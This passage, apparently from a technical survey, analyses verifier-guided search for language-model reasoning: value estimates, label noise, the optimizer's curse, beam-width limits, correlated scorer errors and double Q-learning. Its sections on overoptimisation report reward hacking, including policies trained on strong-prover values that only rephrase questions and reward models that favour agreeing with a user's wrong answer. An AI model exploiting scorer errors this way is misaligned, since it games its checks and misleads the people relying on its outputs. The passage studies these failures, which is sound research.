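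Beam search with the combined score was 8 to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM on competition mathematics. It was also about eight times as compute-efficient as beam search guided by the base policy's value alone. In all these searches, the progress score only guided the search and an ORM chose the final response, so the results are evidence for separating the two roles, not for using one scorer for both.

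### Values under the wrong policy

A scorer trained on the base policy's completions predicts how good a response will be if the base policy finishes it. During a search, however, the program repeatedly samples several continuations and keeps the best. The response therefore follows a different policy from the one in the training data, and the scores can be misleading even if they are exact for the base policy.

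If the program draws K complete responses from a prefix with value V and an exact checker picks out any correct one, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − V)^K. This rises with V, so the prefix with the highest value is still the best choice.

A search that selects among intermediate steps can succeed more often from a prefix with a lower value under the base policy. Suppose 30% of the next steps from prefix A lead to certain success and the rest to certain failure, so A has a value of 0.3. Every next step from prefix B leaves a 40% chance of success, so B has a value of 0.4. The search samples four next steps, keeps the one with the highest value and lets the base policy finish. From A, it succeeds if at least one of the four steps is good, which happens 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). From B, it still succeeds 40% of the time.

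A mismatch in the other direction, where the prover is much stronger than the policy being trained, can be worse. A very capable prover can solve a problem even after a step that only restates the question, so that step gets a value close to 1. When Setlur and colleagues used the values of strong provers as rewards in reinforcement learning, the trained policies produced only rephrasings of the question and never solved it. The values may have been accurate for the provers, but the policies couldn't continue from those steps as the provers would have.

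Search also changes which prefixes the scorer scores. A beam search might keep the top 5 of 20 candidates at each step. After eight steps, the surviving text can be something the base policy would rarely write unaided, and the scorer will have trained on few similar examples. Its scores for such text depend on how the network generalises, as do a finished-text reward model's scores for prefixes. It is hard to predict whether they will be too high or too low.

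Training the scorer on the search's own results, as Feng and colleagues did in their retraining experiments, makes the training prefixes and their continuations more like those the search will produce. But the match is never exact, because a new scorer changes which text the search selects. Changing the beam width or the number of candidates also changes the policy, and therefore the correct values.

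### Noise in the training labels

Even for the right policy, a label that records the share of correct answers among N completions is only an estimate. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, point out that the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. On average, the label therefore equals the true value V, and its variance is

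$$\frac{V(1-V)}{N}$$

The estimate is unbiased, so all of its error is variance. Sun and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same N outcomes has lower variance.

This helps in training, where unbiased errors tend to cancel, as they do when each label is copied from the outcome of one completion (N = 1). But the average is unbiased only for the policy that generated the completions. If the search will continue the text differently, the average is biased, and more completions won't correct it.

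What the score measures also depends on how the developer turns the completions into a label. A common variant labels a prefix 1 if any of its N completions is correct. For a prefix with a value of 0.2 and eight completions, that label averages 0.83. It is a badly biased estimate of the base policy's value, but an unbiased estimate of the value under a policy that gets eight attempts and an exact checker. The choice of label made a modest difference in experiments by Chen and colleagues. With Qwen2.5-7B, BiRM's accuracy in choosing among 512 responses on MATH-500 was 63.4% when the value label was the share of correct completions, 62.8% with the any-correct label and 61.1% with copied outcomes.

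Sun and colleagues reduce the variance of the labels without generating more text. Their method, ComMCS, uses the fact that the value of the current prefix equals the average value of the next steps. A developer who labels every step already has completions from the next step and can mix that step's label into the current step's label without introducing bias.

Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.5, and its next step is equally likely to have a value of 0.3 or 0.7. With eight completions each, the prefix's own label has a variance of 0.031. The next step's label, used to estimate the prefix's value, has a variance of 0.066 because it also depends on which step the policy took. Averaging the two labels, with about twice as much weight on the prefix's own, gives a variance of 0.021, about the same as 12 completions from the prefix alone. In practice the developer has to estimate the distribution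 of next-step values, so the best weights are uncertain. In the paper's simulation, eight completions with ComMCS were about as precise as ten without it. Accuracy on MATH-500 when choosing among 32 responses rose by 2.2 percentage points.

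## Overestimation from picking the highest of many noisy scores

A scorer can be right on average about every candidate and still overestimate the one a search picks. A candidate gets the highest score partly because it is good and partly because the scorer happened to overrate it, and the largest overestimate grows with the number of candidates. This can happen with a single scorer used once, even if the training target is correct and scores are consistent between prefixes.

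### The size of the bias

Suppose n candidates are equally good and the scorer's errors ε₁, …, εₙ are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The winner is then the candidate with the largest error. For any t > 0,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i]}\le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_i \varepsilon_i}\big]\le \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\big]=n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

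The first step uses Jensen's inequality, and the second holds because the maximum is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives a bound of (log n)/t + tσ²/2, which is smallest at t = √(2 log n)/σ. The winner's score is therefore too high by at most σ√(2 log n) on average, and the exact values are somewhat lower.

| Candidates | Exact bias | σ√(2 log n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 1.18σ |
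| 4 | 1.03σ | 1.67σ |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 2.35σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ |

If 16 prefixes all have a 60% chance of success and σ is 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.78 on average.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, described the effect in Q-learning, which updates its estimate for an action using the highest estimated value among the next available actions. An estimate that is too high by chance therefore enters the training target, and later updates pass the error back to earlier actions. With n equally good actions and errors spread evenly between −e and e, they calculated an average overestimate of e(n − 1)/(n + 1), or two thirds of e for five actions. The bias disappears if the best action is so far ahead that the error ranges don't overlap. In one of their simulated robot experiments, learned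 values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. The training method of Mendes and Ritter is open to the same problem because its target is the highest rating among the next states. An ordinary search doesn't change the scorer's weights, so the bias doesn't compound in this way.

In 2006, James Smith and Robert Winkler gave the same effect in decision analysis the name "optimizer's curse". Someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and its true value is at most as high. The chosen option is therefore overestimated by at least as much as the best option is, and the best option's error averages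 zero. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normally distributed or independent. Errors that all the options share do reduce the bias, though, because they move every score together without changing the ranking.

An option can be a fairly good choice even when its estimate is inflated. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three options whose true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ and whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1.

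| Δ | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 42% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |

At Δ = 0.2, the overestimate is almost as large as when the options are identical, but picking the highest estimate finds the best option more often than choosing at random.

### A predicted limit on beam width

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, argue that overestimation sets a limit on how wide a beam search should be. In their model, one of the n candidates at a step is correct and the other n − 1 are wrong. The correct one is better by Δ, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The best of the wrong candidates gets a bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) from being the highest of many, while the correct one, a single draw, gets none. The bonus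 equals the quality gap when the pool reaches

$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

They predict that search helps up to this size and does harm beyond it. The limit rises steeply with the quality of the scorer, from about 2.6 candidates if Δ = σ to 8 if Δ = 2σ and 91 if Δ = 3σ. In their search, each of k prefixes gets k continuations, so n = k² and these limits correspond to beam widths of 1, 2 and 9.

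The experiment used MR-BEN, a benchmark with 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three language models each ran beam search with widths from 1 to 4, where width 1 means a single sample with no selection. One scorer used the model's own perplexity, giving higher scores to text the model found more predictable. The other was Math-Shepherd, a PRM.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
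|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

Between the two widths, accuracy with perplexity as the scorer fell 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, while accuracy with the PRM rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The losses are uncertain. If the two widths are treated as independent samples, the losses are only 1.5 and 1.2 times their standard errors, and the gains are about twice their standard errors. A paired comparison might be more precise, since the same questions appear at both widths. The difference between the two scorers at width 4 is better supported, at 11 to 13 points for Llama and Mistral.

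The experiment also doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ for either scorer. Instead, they inferred the limits from the accuracy results: 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM, whose results never reached a turning point.

They also traced individual failures for Mistral on high-school biology. In 25 cases where the single sample was right and the width-4 search was wrong, the wrong path consistently had the higher score. But a path chosen for its high score from up to 16 candidates will usually outscore an unselected one, whether it is right or wrong. The search's path would probably also score higher in cases where it was right and the single sample was wrong.

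### Why an inflated score need not mean a worse choice

The formula compares the correct candidate with the highest-scoring wrong one. In a large enough pool, the top score goes to a wrong candidate more often than to the correct one. The pool has to be larger than the formula's limit for this to happen, because σ√(2 log(n − 1)) overstates the bonus. Each individual wrong candidate is still less likely to get the top score than the correct one, because its score has the same distribution shifted down by Δ. The table gives the odds for Δ = σ, where the formula's limit is only 2.6 candidates.

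| Candidates, one of them correct | Highest score is the correct one | Random pick is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 25% |
| 16 | 26% | 6% |
| 100 | 8% | 1% |

Selection beats a random draw by a growing factor as the number of candidates rises. The chance of success falls from row to row in the table only because the setup adds wrong candidates and never another correct one. In real sampling, extra candidates are correct as often as the first. If a quarter of all responses are correct and Δ still equals σ, best-of-N returns a correct response 25% of the time with one candidate, 45% with four, 64% with 16 and 80% with 100. An exact checker would reach 99% with 16, so the noise lowers the success rate considerably, but adding candidates still raises it.

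Dalal and colleagues correctly note that the safe width may be larger than their limit, because they assume only one candidate is correct. Their limit is therefore a lower bound on the safe width, so it can't show that wider searches do harm. They also suggest subtracting the expected bias from the highest score. Under their assumptions, this couldn't improve the choice, since the candidate with the highest score is already the most likely to be correct.

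The inflation matters when a search uses the score as a number instead of a ranking. For example, some searches stop early once a score passes a threshold. Suppose every candidate has a true value of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.7. A single candidate passes by luck about 2% of the time, but at least one of 16 passes 31% of the time, and at least one of 100 passes 90% of the time. A system that reports the winner's score to a user as its confidence will tend to overstate that confidence for the same reason. A fresh score from an independent scorer would not have this bias.

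Overestimation alone doesn't explain Llama's drop in accuracy with perplexity. A scorer that produced pure noise would pick steps at random, so accuracy would stay the same as at width 1. If the drop is real, perplexity must have favoured wrong steps, perhaps because generic or repetitive steps are easy to predict.

### Errors that do make the choice worse

One way for a larger pool to do harm is for wrong answers to have more variable scores than correct ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring wrong one. Both maxima rise with N, each in proportion to its own standard deviation. If the scores are normal with equal variances and correct responses have the higher mean, accuracy tends to 1. If wrong responses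 have the larger variance, accuracy eventually tends to 0, however far ahead the correct ones are on average. The two maxima draw level at roughly

$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the scores of correct (c) and wrong (w) responses. With a gap of 1 between the means and σ_w = 1, this is about 260 candidates if σ_c is 0.7, and about 5 × 10²¹ if σ_c is 0.9. Setting σ_c to 0 gives almost exactly the formula of Dalal and colleagues. Their limit amounts to assuming that the scores of correct responses don't vary at all.

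Unequal variances seem to be common. Yano and colleagues used highly ranked reward models to score responses to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more. This is plausible, since wrong answers range from obvious nonsense to convincing mistakes. As N increased, accuracy rose and then fell in some settings, and kept rising or levelled off in others.

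Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, are another cause. Suppose true quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer is exact except for a random 1% of candidates, whose scores get a huge bonus of widely varying size. The highest-scoring candidate's average quality is 1.39 with 10 candidates and 1.53 with 20. With 100, it falls to about 0.9 because 63% of pools that size contain at least one of these errors. With 1,000, it is close to 0, the average for a random draw.

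Heavy-tailed errors can cancel the benefit of picking the highest-scoring candidate. But as long as the errors are unrelated to quality, the pick won't be worse on average than a random one, because better candidates are still more likely to score highest.

The tail also determines how fast the highest score can grow as N increases. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose tails fall off roughly like exp(−x^θ), where θ = 2 corresponds to a normal distribution and smaller values to heavier tails. It bounds the best-of-N reward by a term of order (log N)^{1/θ}. At N = 100, that term is about 2 for θ = 2 and 21 for θ = ½, ignoring constants. Even the second figure is small compared with what reinforcement learning can reach with a heavy-tailed reward, because best-of-N can choose only among responses sampled from the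 base policy.

The most damaging errors directly favour wrong answers. In the downloads problem, the scorer described earlier gives 0.9 to every response that mistakenly counts 54 downloads in the third month. If correct responses score lower and 5% of responses make this mistake, best-of-N returns the mistake 5% of the time with one candidate, 56% with 16 and 99% with 100, because extra candidates mostly add chances to sample it.

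### Overoptimisation in best-of-N

Researchers call a fall in true quality under continued selection on a learned score overoptimisation or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without the cost of human labels. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, let a proxy choose among N responses and checked the gold score of the winner. It rose and then fell, following

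$$R = d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log N-\tfrac{N-1}{N}}$$

The quantity under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between best-of-N and the base policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. The formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The peak is at d = α/(2β). Because d grows so slowly with N, a small improvement in the proxy moves the peak to a much larger N. A peak at d = 2 means about 150 candidates, and one at d = 2.5 means about 1,400.

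Gao and colleagues saw that ordinary noise could not fully explain the fall in true quality they observed. If true quality and the error are normal and independent, each extra point of score comes with Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)) extra points of true quality on average, or half a point if the variances are equal. This share is constant, so true quality would keep rising with the score. The fall requires some other kind of error, such as those above.

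Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also considered the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and found that the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons used in training and K is the divergence from the base policy, about log N − 1 for best-of-N. The useful number of candidates therefore grows roughly in proportion to the training data. But the gain itself grows very slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 12%. The law describes a ceiling on the gain and doesn't cover how far true reward falls if a search goes past the useful number of candidates.

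Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which true reward declines while the learned score keeps rising. For best-of-N, only the ranking of the scores matters. Let u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1, among the scores of the base policy's responses, and r(u) the average true reward at that percentile. The winner of N has a percentile with density N u^{N−1}, so its expected true reward is

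$$f(N)=\int_0^1 r(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

and the threshold is where the derivative of f is zero. As an example, suppose that r(u) = u for the lower 95% of scores and that everything in the top 5% is worthless. Then f(N) = N/(N + 1) × 0.95^{N+1}, which is 0.45 for one candidate, peaks at 0.62 for four and falls to 0.07 for 50. If only the top 1% is worthless, the peak is at nine or ten candidates.

Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that f changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward. That is too general, because f changes direction twice if the top 0.1% of scores in the example belong to perfect responses. It rises to 0.62, falls to about 0.09 at 80 candidates and then climbs above 0.99 at 5,000. The claim holds if r(u) changes direction at most once. In their experiments with small trained proxies, true reward rose and then fell in some runs, while other proxies conflicted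 with the true reward from the start.

Ordinary accuracy tests give little information about r(u) near the top, where the highest-scoring candidate in a large pool falls. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore estimates the relation between score rank and true utility on an audit set and uses it as a signal for limiting the number of candidates.

### Regret bounds that grow with N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the harm without assuming any particular distribution of errors. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base policy's responses. The regret is how much less true reward best-of-N earns on average than some better policy π*. For large enough N, and apart from constants, it is at most

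$$R_{\max}\,\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward. The coverage coefficient C measures how rare the responses of π* are under the base policy. If π* returns only correct responses, in the same proportions as the base policy, and the base policy is right 5% of the time, C is 20. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a good response is more likely to be in the pool. The second grows because best-of-N can make any response up to N times as likely as it was under the base policy, including those the scorer overrates. The average squared error of the winner can therefore be N times as large.

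For the worst errors, the second term is unavoidable. If one response in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score, and the scorer is exact everywhere else, its root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Yet with 10,000 candidates, best-of-N returns a worthless response 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, up to logarithmic factors, for suitably chosen problems. They also found the rise and fall in practice, on grade-school mathematics with a public reward model. But the bound describes the worst case, and the decline never occurs when errors are independent and normal with equal variance.

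Part of the harm comes from always taking the highest score. With such a scorer, the best regret that any selection method can guarantee is of order √(Cε²), which doesn't grow with N. Huang and colleagues give a more cautious selection rule that achieves it.

The scorer's own numbers don't show this overestimation. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) contrasts the regret with the win rate, the chance that the selected response scores at least as high as a fresh one from the base policy. For best-of-N, the win rate is N/(N + 1), or 99% for N = 100, even if the scorer assigns random numbers.

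For the same amount of generated text, a guided search can select much more strongly for high scores than best-of-N does. Choosing the best of four continuations at each of ten steps takes 40 generated steps, as many as four complete responses. Best-of-4 makes a response at most four times as likely as under the base policy, while the guided search can multiply a response's probability by four at every step, or by about a million over ten steps. It can therefore regularly return errors too rare to appear in any test on the base policy's own responses.

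## Errors shared between the search score and the final score

A search tends to keep the candidates that its scorer overrates. Most of this overrating remains if the same scorer also produces the final score, but much of it may disappear if a different scorer does, because the second scorer won't necessarily overrate the same candidates. How much remains depends on the correlation between the errors of the search score and those of the final score.

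### A model with two scores

A simple model makes this precise. Neither the model nor the calculations based on it come from a published paper.

Suppose a candidate has true quality q, a search score of q + a and a final score of q + b. The errors a and b are normally distributed with mean zero, standard deviation σ and correlation ρ. Errors on different candidates are independent. A candidate's two errors are always equal if ρ = 1, as when a search uses one score twice, and are independent if ρ = 0.

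On average, a candidate whose search score is too high by a has a final score that is too high by ρa. So if n candidates are equally good and the search picks the one with the highest search score, the average error in the winner's final score is

$$\mathbb{E}[b_{\text{winner}}]=\rho\;\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i a_i\big]$$

With 100 candidates and σ = 0.1, the winner's search score is 0.25 too high on average. Its final score is too high by an average of 0.25 if ρ = 1, 0.05 if ρ = 0.2, and 0 if ρ = 0. If the search and final errors have different standard deviations, σ_a and σ_b, the final score's average error is ρσ_b/σ_a times the search score's, instead of ρ times.

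### A worse estimate and a worse choice

An inflated final score makes the result look better than it is. It can also make the result itself worse, but only if the search leaves more than one candidate to choose between by final score.

If a search ends with a single response, any final scorer would select it. A shared error then affects only the estimate of the response's quality. The error can still do harm if a system uses that estimate to decide whether to show the response, search again or ask a person.

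If several responses survive, the final score can correct the search's mistakes, but only to the extent that its errors differ from the search's. Suppose two responses survive with true qualities of 0.6 and 0.5. The search scored the better one correctly at 0.60 and overrated the worse one by 0.25, at 0.75. With σ = 0.1, the chance that the worse response also gets the higher final score is as follows.

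| Correlation ρ | Average final score of the worse response | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 58% |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 100% |

This example assumes the search has already made a mistake. Averaged over all cases, an independent second score improves the choice less than you might expect from the table. Suppose a program picks the response with the highest average of the two scores from 100 finished responses, and that response quality and the errors in each score have a standard deviation of 0.1. Its pick is better than a typical response by 0.18 if ρ = 1 and by 0.20 if ρ = 0. With a perfect scorer, the gain would be 0.25.

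The benefit can be much larger when the errors are systematic. In the downloads problem, a second scorer that detects the common mistake would reject every response that the faulty scorer rates at 0.9.

Using the final score to choose among several surviving responses also inflates the winner's final score. If ten equally good responses survive and the one with the highest independent final score is chosen, that score will be about 0.15 too high on average when its error has standard deviation σ = 0.1. An unbiased estimate of the winner's quality would need a third independent score.

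### Why averaging scores helps less than it seems

Averaging many scores removes only the part of the error that they don't share. If m scores have errors with standard deviation σ, and any two of the errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

$$\frac{m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2}=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

The second term approaches zero as m grows, but the first doesn't. With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the average error is as follows.

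| Correlation ρ | One score | 4 scores | 16 scores | Unlimited scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.079 | 0.073 | 0.071 |

Put another way, m correlated scores are worth as much as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ.

In a tree search, the averaged scores belong to different texts, so ρ is the correlation between one scorer's errors on those texts. Monte Carlo tree search averages the scores below a branch, where all the texts begin with the same prefix. If the network overrates something in that prefix, the error is likely to appear in every score. With ρ = 0.5, the average over 400 visits is less reliable than the average of two independent scores. But the exploration term in the search rule shrinks with the number of visits, as if each visit had brought new information. The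 search can therefore treat a wrong average as highly reliable.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) provides some evidence for this kind of correlation. GRPO trains a language model by comparing several responses to the same prompt, and the paper finds that one verifier's errors on such a group are correlated. It argues that adding more verifiers to a majority vote doesn't address the problem at all. That seems too strong, because a vote would still reduce the errors if different verifiers misjudged different groups, though not by much if they misjudged the same ones.

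In an ensemble, several models score the same text, so ρ is the correlation between their errors. Adding another model helps only if it makes different errors from the others.

### Errors that cancel

Some shared errors don't change which response the search returns. If a scorer rates every response to a prompt 0.3 too high, responses with true qualities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 get scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, so their ranking stays the same.

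Reward models trained on preferences have an arbitrary offset of this kind. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Helping or Herding?* that the training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant C(x) to every score for prompt x leaves the loss unchanged. The offset is a problem for ensembles that take the lowest or the median score, because a model with a low constant for some prompt would always supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

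An offset does matter when a search compares a score with a fixed number. In the example above, a search that stops once a response scores 0.75 would stop at the third response, whose true quality is only 0.5. A system that divides computation between prompts would also give this prompt too little, because the offset raises its responses' scores above their true quality.

Offsets also make ρ harder to measure. Suppose two scores share an offset that varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, and each score also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every response. Their errors have a correlation of 0.9 across all prompts but zero among responses to the same prompt, so the second score is a fully independent check on the choice between those responses. A correlation computed over many prompts can therefore greatly overstate how much shared errors harm that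 choice, though it is the right one to use when scores are compared with a threshold.

An error cancels only if it affects all the candidates the search is comparing. An error that affects every response starting with the same wrong step raises that whole branch above the others.

Overrating a poor response in best-of-N is also harmless as long as its score stays below the winner's. Similarly, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that in reinforcement learning, giving a response the wrong reward usually does little harm if that reward is below the policy's average, because training generally doesn't make the response more likely.

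### Why consistency ties the errors together

Bellman consistency stops errors from compounding over a long response, but it makes a prefix's error depend on the errors of the finished responses. This argument is a short derivation, not a result from the literature.

For a consistent scorer f, a prefix's score f(s) is the average score of the base policy's completions y, just as its value V(s) is the average of their true rewards r(y). Subtracting one from the other gives

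$$f(s)-V(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(y)-r(y)\mid s\big]$$

The error in a prefix's score is therefore the average error in the final scores of its continuations. If the search keeps a prefix that the scorer overrates by 0.2 and the base policy finishes it, the scorer will also overrate the finished response by 0.2 on average. In the model with two scores, the share of the prefix's error passed on to the final score is exactly 1.

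Suppose a scorer overrates any finished response by 0.4 if it contains the phrase "it is easy to verify that". Half of the continuations of prefix A contain the phrase, and none of the continuations of prefix B do. Every continuation of A has a true quality of 0.4, and every continuation of B has a true quality of 0.5.

1. The continuations of A score 0.8 with the phrase and 0.4 without it, so a consistent scorer gives A a score of 0.6. It gives B a score of 0.5.
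2. The search keeps A, although B is better.
3. The search samples four continuations of A. The chance that at least one contains the phrase is 94%.
4. The same scorer picks a response with the phrase and gives it 0.8, twice its true quality.

A scorer that ignored the phrase when scoring prefixes would score A at 0.4 and correctly keep B. But that scorer would be inconsistent, and its inconsistencies could compound over a long response. With a single scorer, consistency prevents this compounding but also prevents the final score from correcting the prefix scores on average.

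A consistent scorer passes on the error in a prefix's score in full, even when the correlation ρ between prefix errors and final errors is low. The share passed on, ρσ_b/σ_a, equals 1, so ρ equals σ_a/σ_b, the standard deviation of the prefix errors divided by that of the final errors. If half of all prefixes are like A and the other half like B, these standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.17, and ρ is only 0.58. The correlation is lower because the final errors also vary for other reasons.

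A scorer can be inconsistent and still make strongly correlated errors in the search score and the final score, because the same weights and training data produce both.

Using a separate scorer for the final response keeps errors in the search score out of the final score. An exact checker would give the response in the example its true reward, but it couldn't recover B.

### Separate estimates in reinforcement learning

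Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used a second estimate to reduce overestimation. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt divides the data at random into two sets and estimates every option's value from each. He uses one set of estimates to pick the best option and takes that option's value from the other. Because the errors are independent, the second estimate is right on average for the chosen option. On average, it underestimates the value of the best option, since the first set sometimes leads to the wrong choice.

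In one experiment, a program learned the value of 170 different bets in roulette. A one-dollar bet loses about five cents on average, and the program could also stop playing, which has a value of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates, ordinary Q-learning with one common learning-rate schedule valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. The errors were almost the same for all bets, so they hardly affected the comparison between bets, but they made every bet look far better than stopping. Double Q-learning came close to the true values much faster.

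Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, adapted the idea to neural networks that play Atari games. In their method, Double DQN, the current network picks an action and an older copy of the same network evaluates it. Using the copy adds little computation, but they note that the two roles are "not fully decoupled". The method still reduced overestimation and improved play. In two games where ordinary training had overestimated most, scores dropped when the overestimation began, so it harmed play as well as the estimates.

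The amount of the network that the two estimates share makes a clear difference. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two value functions with different amounts of sharing on 57 Atari games and compared them with Double DQN.

| Relation between the two value functions | Overestimation | Game score compared with Double DQN |
|---|---|---|
| One is an older copy of the other (Double DQN) | In 56 of 57 games | – |
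| Separate output layers on one shared network | Lower than Double DQN in 42 games | 31% higher |
| Only the early layers shared | Lower still, often underestimates | 32% higher |
| Separate networks | Lowest, often underestimates | 23% higher |

Training the two functions on separate data reduced overestimation further, but it made play much worse when the functions also had separate networks. Sharing helps a network learn, so the least correlated pair of estimates was not the most useful.

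These figures don't carry over directly to language-model search, because a search doesn't train the scorer on its own inflated estimates. But the effect of sharing layers is relevant to any network with separate reward and value outputs, because the shared layers can still make the errors in the two scores similar.

### Reward models with shared training

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much of the inflation in a winning response's score also appears when a related model scores that response. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, producing 25 reward models with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. One of these models picked the best of N responses, and the others scored its choice. The table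 gives the average scores for the largest models they compared, which had 3 billion parameters.

| Scorer | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Average before selection | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| The model that made the choice | 2.88 | 2.29 |
| Other models from the same pretraining run | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Models from other pretraining runs | 2.35 | 1.96 |

The model that chose a summary scored it 0.53 higher than models from other pretraining runs did, but only 0.25 higher than models from the same run did, a little under half the full gap. For dialogue, the same-run gap was about 60% of the full gap. Even the full gap probably understates how much the score is inflated, because all 25 models learned from the same preferences and may share errors that these comparisons can't detect.

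Ensembles showed the same pattern. A larger reward model compared the chosen summary with one written without selection. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time when a single model chose it, 87.3% with an ensemble of five models from one pretraining run, and 90.0% with an ensemble of five models from different pretraining runs.

No ensemble removed the errors that all its members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on the ensemble's scores, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long, and a model trained for factual accuracy learned to leave out numbers. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the base policy than best-of-N, so these effects might be weaker in a search. But every member of the ensemble favoured these features, so averaging their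 scores couldn't correct the preference.

These were small models from 2023, but newer reward models have shared biases too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was preceded by "I'm not entirely sure". Adding such a phrase to the correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement with the user higher in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions where they otherwise ranked the correct answer first.

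Other biases differed between models. The oldest of the five favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected. An ensemble containing both kinds might cancel some of the length bias, but it would keep the bias against uncertainty. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases involving length, uncertainty and position by removing one or a few directions from a model's internal representation. This failed for the bias towards agreeing with the user because it also removed useful information.

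### Correlated errors between language models

Using a scorer from another company doesn't guarantee independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. The 33% baseline is probably too low, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for company.

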